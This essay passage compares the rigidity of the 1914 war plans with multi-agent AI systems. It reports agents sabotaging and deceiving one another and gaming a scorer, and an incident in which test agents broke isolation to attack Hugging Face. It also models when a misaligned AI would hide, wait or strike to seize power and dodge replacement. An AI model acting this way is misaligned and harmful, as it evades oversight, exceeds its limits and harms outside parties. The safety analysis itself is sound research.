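With ten agents and an error rate *p* of 2 per cent each, the chance of failure is about 18 per cent. If a coordinator catches a share *d* of the errors, *p* becomes *p*(1 − *d*). Catching three-quarters of them reduces the chance of failure to about 5 per cent.

The same work cites measurements by Kim and colleagues in which errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams without coordination and 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. In the model, this would mean the coordinator caught about 74 per cent of errors. But the two factors are very unlikely to be ratios of failed tasks. Teams with a coordinator completed only 46.3 per cent of their tasks, so a single agent that failed 4.4 times less often would have completed about 88 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the large gains Kim and Liu report for teams. The factors probably measure something narrower, so they are better evidence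 for the ranking of the two structures than for any exact figure.

A coordinator that passes on errors without catching them makes matters worse. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models a false claim as an infection. In each round, an agent passes the claim to a neighbour with probability β and corrects it with probability δ. At first the claim spreads if

βρ > δ

where ρ measures how well connected the network is (it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections). For a coordinator linked to nine workers, ρ is 3. For ten agents in a line, it is about 1.9. If agents correct 30 per cent of false claims in each round, a claim spreads through the coordinator's team once β exceeds 10 per cent, but along the line only once it exceeds about 16 per cent. In the experiments, errors also spread fast through hubs and more slowly through decentralized groups.

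These results are compatible, because a coordinator can both check work and spread mistakes. The German General Staff checked its timetables carefully, but when Moltke assumed that France would never stay neutral, every army corps based its calendar on that assumption.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* tested larger teams on more closely connected work. Teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that made it into the program fell steeply as teams grew. In teams of 80, these models proposed 876 and 980 changes and left most of them unfinished. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

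Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided these conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files, much as departments avoid disputes by keeping to their own work. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. All the games were bad, but the differences between models suggest that Cemri and colleagues were somewhat too pessimistic about what better models could do for coordination.

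### Knowledge that stays in one place

In July 1914 the chancellor negotiated without knowing the date of the attack on Liège, although the General Staff knew it. Copies of one model can also have different information. Suppose four copies must choose between two suppliers. The first supplier has three advantages, and every copy has information about all three. The second has four, but each copy has information about only one, different from the others'. Each copy therefore has three reasons to choose the first supplier and one to choose the second, although together they have four reasons to choose the second.

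Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this kind, 400 times for each model, and had them discuss the choice and then vote. Groups of Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, though a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If the four agents had voted by coin toss, the better option would have won a majority 31 per cent of the time, so most of these groups gained little or nothing from talking.

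Agents sometimes kept their own fact to themselves, or dropped it once the others seemed to agree. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one such case, in which an agent had the right answer to a forecasting task but gave way when its peers criticized it. It also describes one case of a related fault, in which agents worked in sequence and the later ones stated a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

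Making agents trust a lone dissenter more could help, but it could also let one unreliable agent mislead everyone. Anthropic tested this risk separately by having an agent choose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can apparently become both more willing to listen to a dissenter and harder to fool. German leaders needed both abilities on 1 August 1914, when a lone telegram from London contradicted the war plan and turned out to be mistaken.

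### The same mistake many times

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices when they start from similar information. When 30 of Anthropic's agents began a project at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their first piece of work. In another experiment, agents sharing a limited computer system all asked for time on it as often as possible. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

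This makes a copy's second opinion less valuable. Suppose five reviewers each misjudge a plan 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. If all five always make the same mistake, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the same as a single reviewer. If they judge alike in half of all cases and independently in the rest, the figure is about 13 per cent. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes making systems reliable by having several agents do the same work and accepting the answer they agree on. This works only to the extent that the agents make their mistakes in different cases.

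The general staffs had some of this diversity, though it did not always help them. General Michel correctly predicted the German march through Belgium, but his colleagues rejected his plan. A staff of identical copies might not include a dissenter like Michel at all. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to differ more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. A developer could also give some copies different information, or order them to argue against the plan.

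### Copies with different orders

Bostrom's argument assumes that the copies have the same goal. Today's agents get much of their purpose from their instructions, so copies of the same model can work against each other when their instructions differ. Anthropic asked three copies to translate a program, each into a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. With every model it tested, the copies soon began to treat each other as saboteurs. They shut down each other's work, locked each other out of the machine and disguised what they were doing.

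In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent won by force or the agents never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, often after the agents realized they had received conflicting orders. Some runs with Mythos models reached a truce only after one agent had locked the others out, so greater ability made force quicker and agreement more likely.

Government departments quarrel for similar reasons, since each has its own instructions and sees the others as obstacles. The agents in the experiment had no careers or budgets to defend, so conflicting orders were enough to make them quarrel. The result is weaker evidence about copies whose training had given them a strong common aim, which is closer to the case Bostrom had in mind.

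### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95 per cent of the agents were instances of one internal research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so the group was close to an organization of copies.

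Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and they looked for a way to deceive the automated scorer. Within hours they could produce the expected answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. Hundreds of them spent days looking for a way around this check, which OpenAI's version did not include. METR concludes that the agents could have received full marks by submitting their answers.

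The mistaken belief also persisted when one agent took over from another. The agent that had started the main message board was running short of budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget, and told it that the scorer was strict. The newcomer became the chief organizer and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those issued on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of these assignments. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

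The agents also invented office procedures. They named owners for shared resources and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from acting. When one owner stopped replying, another agent looked up what the group had done before, announced a countdown, and acted when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before acting. Some agents ignored the holds.

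### How the attack spread

The attack spread mostly without orders. On the morning of 11 July, after one agent had reported a first success and another had confirmed it, hundreds stopped what they were doing to take part. METR looked at 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours. The share of them taking part rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent during the day, though some may have helped only briefly.

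Another AI model classified the reasons that 100 agents gave in the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared resources or access | 66 |
| To see what they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
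| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

These classifications, which METR did not check in detail, suggest that the agents moved together mainly because they had the same problem and the same hopes. The agents all turned in one direction within hours of reading the same news, whereas an army in 1914 needed a signed order and thousands of telegrams to do so.

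### Objections and promises

Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. METR found one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but the attack continued without it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because this might do harm, but it kept using the access it had obtained. METR may have missed other agents that objected, since some of its searches covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, although that model had taken part in the attack and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

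In one case an objection did hold the group back. An agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be manipulative. It asked the board for consent or a veto, another agent weighed the ethical concerns, and the group did not pursue the idea. Because the agent asked before acting, others could easily stop it. Nobody had asked the board for consent or a veto on the attack as a whole.

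Some agents also pressed others to keep their promises. Several experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. One agent agreed to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, because the result could help hundreds of agents. The reluctant agent noted that the step could not be undone, but decided that it had to go ahead for the sake of fairness and continuity. METR could not confirm whether it ran the experiment.

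This resembles escalation of commitment, which means persisting with a failing course because of what one has already put into it. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists the usual explanations: the project seems nearly finished, the money already spent cannot be recovered, or the decision-maker feels responsible for the original choice. The reluctant agent instead felt bound by a promise to others. It also believed it had little to lose, since it had already seen the answer to its task and expected the scorer to disqualify it. That belief was wrong too, and the agent could still have passed the task it was offering to give up.

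Agents did not always do what they had promised. The one that had first proposed a risky experiment withdrew from it minutes before the end of its own task because it judged that the risk outweighed the benefit. The group could also drop methods that failed. After one agent lost its run in a dangerous test, others warned everybody within about ten minutes not to repeat it. When agents proposed theories about why their machines kept restarting, others soon disproved them with new cases. Yet the group kept working around the imaginary check, perhaps because no agent had started from a different reading of the paper.

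The attack lost most of its force at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them. It adds that the attack had revealed little useful information about the scorer, so some agents may already have been abandoning it. Hugging Face blocked the remaining agents on 13 July. A few noticed they had lost access and decided to wait for it to return, while others went back to attacking OpenAI's internal systems.

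## Would an AI planning to seize power be locked in as the general staffs were?

Nobody has yet seen an AI system try to seize power; the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test. Anything written about an AI seizing power is therefore argument, sometimes told as a story. There is evidence on only some parts of the question, such as how well models judge their own chances and how readily developers stop a training run.

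Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) separates the claim that some misaligned systems will seek power from the further claim that they will disempower humanity. An AI that tried too early and failed would support only the first claim. Two fictional accounts give more detail. AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a company called OpenBrain through a series of systems, including Agent-4 and Agent-5. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells the story of an AI named Sable.

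The table sets the six sources of rigidity in 1914 beside their likely counterparts in an AI of this kind.

| Source of rigidity | In 1914 | In an AI preparing to seize power | How strongly it carries over | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical ties between parts | Trains, depots and billets all depended on one timetable | Few ties in software, more wherever the plan needs machines, buildings or people | Partly | Argument |
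| Speed pays | Generals expected to lose ground with each day's delay | Fear of discovery, of replacement by a newer model, or of a rival AI | Strongly if people can see the preparations, weakly if they cannot | Argument |
| Reputation and promises | Alliances and public threats | Deals with people or other AIs, who could expose it if it withdrew | Partly | Mostly argument |
| Divided knowledge | The chancellor did not know the date of the raid on Liège | Copies that have different records of events | Weakly for a unified planner, strongly for a loose group | Experiments with groups of agents |
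| Organizational interests | Armies protected their budgets and independence | Copies have no careers, but their instructions can conflict | Weakly | A few experiments |
| Psychology | Faith in the attack, fear of looking weak | Overconfidence, and imitation of its own earlier behaviour | Uncertain | Tests on programming and other short tasks |

### A hidden plan with many parts

The case for lock-in starts from secrecy. An AI that people could still switch off would have to prepare without their noticing, and each part of its plan would give them another chance to notice. Suppose the plan has 20 parts, and people have a 1 per cent chance each month of discovering any one of them. If these chances are independent, all 20 stay hidden for a month with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. By the end of the fourth month, the chance that all are still hidden is below half. The AI would also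 want all the parts to be ready at about the same time, since any part that was ready early could be discovered before it was used. That would give the AI a tight timetable, even without the railway schedules that constrained the general staffs.

Cancelling such a plan would also be difficult. The AI would have to hide or undo what it had already done, and people who later found traces might not believe it had changed its mind. Other AIs might know about the plan too. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith considers a system that cares only about its reward for the current task. If it had evidence that other AIs were planning a takeover, and could get more reward by showing this to humans, it would have a reason to inform on them.

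The Alignment Forum's article *Treacherous Turn* quotes the researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote in 2016 that "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". He was arguing that an AI with limited resources would find it easier to acquire human values than to fake them. If he is right about lies, an AI that did fake human values would find it increasingly difficult to wait before seizing power.

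This argument holds only if people act on what they discover. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as though it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Their probes also suggest that it often thinks about deception. But the evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, so in the story, being discovered does it little harm.

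### One mind that can change its plans

The opposite view is that an AI would stay flexible because one mind would hold both the plan and its purpose. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a video version of the story, Yudkowsky and Soares compare Sable to 200,000 brains that share memories. In AI 2027, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a memory bank and work together almost as a single mind. Unlike Bethmann Hollweg, a planner like this could not find itself negotiating without knowing the date of its own attack. It could also replace a bad plan without first persuading a general staff.

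In AI 2027, the AIs use this flexibility mostly to wait. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain is about to let it design its own successor. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it gains influence through ordinary politics instead. It later reaches an agreement with its Chinese rival, and the system they create, Consensus-1, waits unusually long because delay makes its success more certain. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues more generally that an AI could wait because, with no natural lifespan, it can plan much further ahead than people usually do.

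These stories assume the unity that makes their AIs flexible. The copies of today's models that Anthropic and METR studied often kept facts to themselves or shared the same false belief for days. AI 2027 also expects unity to come late. In its notes, large organizations of Agent-2 copies work poorly, and even Agent-4 has a jumble of conflicting drives. The pace of both stories is also a poor guide. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose a slow version that readers could follow, and that a much faster one was also plausible.

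Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a catastrophe that might need no common plan. Many automated systems run companies, police forces and armies, and some of them have learned to seek influence. Those systems behave well as long as doing so brings them more influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes some systems fail, which puts others in conditions they were not trained for. Once people could no longer recover from a general breakdown, the influence-seeking systems would have no more reason to cooperate.

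If AI systems each responded to what the others had just done, they could start a cascade that no central command could call off, because nobody had ordered it. This would resemble the way the alliances spread the war in 1914 more than any single army's plan. Even if every system could replan in seconds, the cascade might only move faster.

### How much speed pays

A third view is that an AI's rigidity would depend on its situation, above all on how much it gains by moving quickly and whether people can see it preparing. Let *p* be its chance of success if it acts now. Waiting a month would raise this by *g*, but there is a probability *d* that people discover the plan in the meantime and end it. Waiting is better when:

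(1 − d)(p + g) > p

If *p* is 50 per cent and the risk of discovery is 1 per cent a month, the AI should wait for any improvement of more than about half a percentage point. At a risk of 5 per cent, the improvement must be more than 2.6 points, and at 20 per cent, more than 12.5. The AI can therefore be patient if people cannot see it preparing, but close monitoring puts it under pressure to act or give up.

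An AI might also hurry because it expects to become weaker. Sjöström (2024) argues that even a party that only wants security may attack preemptively or preventively. An AI might act preemptively if it feared that people would shut it down this week, or preventively if it feared that monitoring would be much better next year.

Promises might not remove the second fear. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that rapid increases in AI capabilities would make it hard for AIs and humans to make credible bargains, because whichever side grew stronger could break its word. He also expects each side to misjudge the other's strength, since AI capabilities are hard to measure.

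How far ahead the AI's goals reach matters too. If a takeover will be impossible for at least six months, a system that cares only about its reward for today's task has no reason to prepare one. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with "schemers", which many writers imagine as having very long-term goals. He thinks schemers are more likely to do deliberately poor work, including "early undermining".

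The situation seems a better guide than secrecy or unity alone. It explains why Agent-5 waits, since it is gaining strength and nobody is supervising it effectively. It also explains why an equally capable AI under closer supervision might rush, and it fits the crises of 1913 and 1962, in which armed forces could get ready and then wait. But the calculation assumes the AI can estimate *p*, *g* and *d* reasonably well.

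### If people discovered the preparations

If an AI learned that people had found its preparations, it could stop or go ahead early. Suppose it values success at 1 and complete failure at 0. It should go ahead if the chance that a rushed attempt succeeds is greater than the value to it of whatever it keeps by stopping. If it expects people to delete it whatever it does, stopping is worth zero, and even a 2 per cent chance of success is better. If it expects them to keep it running under closer supervision, and it values that at 0.3, it should stop unless a rushed attempt has more than a 30 per cent chance of success.

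So the AI's freedom to stop depends partly on how people treat an AI that stops. But promising lenient treatment also gives an AI less reason not to start preparing, because it would have little to fear from discovery. A promise might work better if it applied only to an AI that revealed its plan before anyone found it. The AI would also have to believe the promise, and Goldstein expects that to be difficult.

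The ability to act at once on discovery has a less obvious effect, which is to make waiting more attractive. Discovery then leaves the AI with a chance *q* instead of nothing, so waiting is better when:

(1 − d)(p + g) + dq > p

With *p* at 50 per cent, *d* at 20 per cent and *q* at 30 per cent, the AI should wait if waiting would gain it more than 5 points, rather than 12.5. American bomber crews on alert could wait for much the same reason. But false alarms then become more dangerous. If a developer paused the AI for a routine security repair, the AI might mistake the pause for discovery and act.

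In 1914 Germany could see Russia calling up its reservists, and each government had diplomats who could explain what it was doing. An AI and its developers would have no similar way to explain their actions to each other, and the developers might not know that the AI was doing anything that needed explaining.

### Likelier, earlier or harder to call off

Whether lock-in makes an attempt to seize power more likely depends on whether the AI foresees it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI considers preparing to seize power on 100 occasions. On 40 of them, the prospects look good enough to begin, but on 30 of those 40 it later learns something that makes it wish it had not. The prospects would look good enough on only eight occasions if it knew it could not stop after beginning.

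| | Begins preparing | Goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Can stop freely | 40 | 10 |
| Cannot stop, and knows it | 8 | 8 |
| Cannot stop, and does not know it | 40 | 40 |

An AI that expects to be locked in is careful about starting, so lock-in slightly reduces the number of attempts. If the AI doesn't foresee the lock-in, it makes four times as many attempts as it would if it could stop, and most of them are attempts it no longer wants to make. Bethmann Hollweg was close to this position for most of July 1914. A unified planner would be more likely to foresee lock-in than a loose group of agents, because no agent in the group would know how much the others had already done.

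An AI that knew it could not stop an attempt once it had started would have a reason to wait until it had learned more and then finish quickly, which might give people less warning. Fear of discovery and replacement, rather than lock-in itself, would make it start earlier.

The prospect of being replaced could easily matter more to an AI's decision than anything in its plan. If an AI values success at 1, failure at 0 and its present situation at 0.7, it should attempt to seize power only if its chance of success is above 70 per cent. If it learns that developers will soon retrain it to have different goals, it might value its situation at 0.2, and any chance above 20 per cent would be enough.

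### Would an AI overrate its chances?

The generals of 1914 wrongly believed that attacking was to their advantage. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found broadly similar overconfidence in three AI models. Agents attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and other copies of the same model estimated their chance of success during and after the work.

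| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three-quarters through | Estimate for the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell as the work went on, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet", but it fell about as much on tasks the agents went on to solve as on those they failed. A planner with this fault would gain little from a chance to stop partway, because it would call off good attempts about as readily as bad ones. Consulting other models before the work started would not have helped much either, because all three models agreed on whether an attempt would pass for 87 per cent of the tasks, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct. Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence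 by up to 15 points.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether overconfidence leads to bad decisions. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, chosen so that a model could complete about half. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Every model overestimated its chances, but its choices were roughly rational given those estimates. Some models learned to accept fewer contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, though its estimates had barely improved.

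In a separate test on longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell. The two studies used different tasks, and Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work how confident it was, rather than asking a second copy watching it. An AI preparing to seize power would also be judging its own work, so the result from Barkan and colleagues may be more relevant.

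Even if most AIs judged their chances well, the first to try might not. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Suppose 100 AIs each have a 30 per cent chance of success, and each will act only if it estimates its chance at 60 per cent or more. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points, each has only about a 2.3 per cent chance of acting by mistake, but the chance that at least one does is about 90 per cent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, however, so 100 copies would not give 100 independent chances of error. A careful AI could also allow for the effect by requiring a higher estimate before acting.

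None of this amounts to a cult of the offensive. Officers believed in the attack partly because it served their armies, whereas these models overestimated their ability at ordinary programming. An AI with the same fault might overestimate its ability to stay hidden just as badly, and so wait too long. A bias towards attack could come from training on human writing, which includes many stories about AIs that rebel. AI 2027 mentions in passing that ideas from science fiction seem to influence how models behave, but neither experiment tested this.

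Barkan and colleagues think poor self-knowledge currently limits the danger from misaligned AI, though they warn that self-knowledge could improve quickly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) sets agents the goal of stating, at every step, the probability that the whole task will succeed. An agent that could do this reliably would waste less of its users' time. If it were misaligned, it would also make fewer hopeless attempts to seize power and choose better times to try.

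### Could people change course in time?

The people responsible for an AI have plans and habits too. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders keep using Agent-4 because they fear losing their lead, much as the generals feared each day's delay. At least one real developer has been more willing to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company paused access to a model it had trained for long tasks, after limited internal use revealed failures that its tests had missed.

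A larger pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It then examined each kind of work separately and restarted some of it under new controls. Sazonov had wanted a partial measure of this sort, but the Russian army could not give him one. The pause was expensive, however, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports experts' estimates that the computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

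OpenAI also made pausing the default when staff are unsure. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. In 1914, by contrast, an official who had doubts had to persuade someone to stop the mobilization.

The rule may still be slow for the systems it is meant to control. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something, so up to an hour could pass before anyone pauses anything. The copies of Agent-4 in AI 2027 think about 50 times as fast as a person, so an hour would give each copy the equivalent of 50 hours to think.

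In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the company had teams of agents look for ways out of its closed environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access, NDTV reports. An earlier review by METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but Mint's *OpenAI resumes AI model training offline after series of breakout events* notes that they had not verified this.

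These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop when there has been a clear incident and it expects to restart within weeks. We can infer less from them about the choice OpenBrain's committee faces, where the evidence is ambiguous and the pause might last months. For a company two months ahead of its nearest competitor, a two-week pause uses up about a quarter of the lead.

Governments might find it harder to hold back if they believed that the first country to build very advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage. RAND researchers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, conclude that a preventive attack on a rival's AI project is most likely when leaders believe this. As in 1914, the belief could have this effect even if it were false.

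A pause also helps only if people use the extra time to change course, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* In an alternative ending to AI 2027, the United States does this by bringing in outside researchers and switching to a design whose reasoning people can read, which lets them catch misalignment as it appears.

An AI that delays could become harder to stop. Christiano points out in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that large numbers of fast, expert AI systems would make the world difficult for people to understand, and that people would come to depend on them. In the AI 2027 scenario, officials agree early on to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres. But within a few months of Agent-5's arrival, senior officials consult the AI for hours a day, and losing it would feel to them like losing a close friend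 and a laptop at once. By the middle of 2028 it is also managing much of the economy, so the officials could no longer shut it down without doing great damage.
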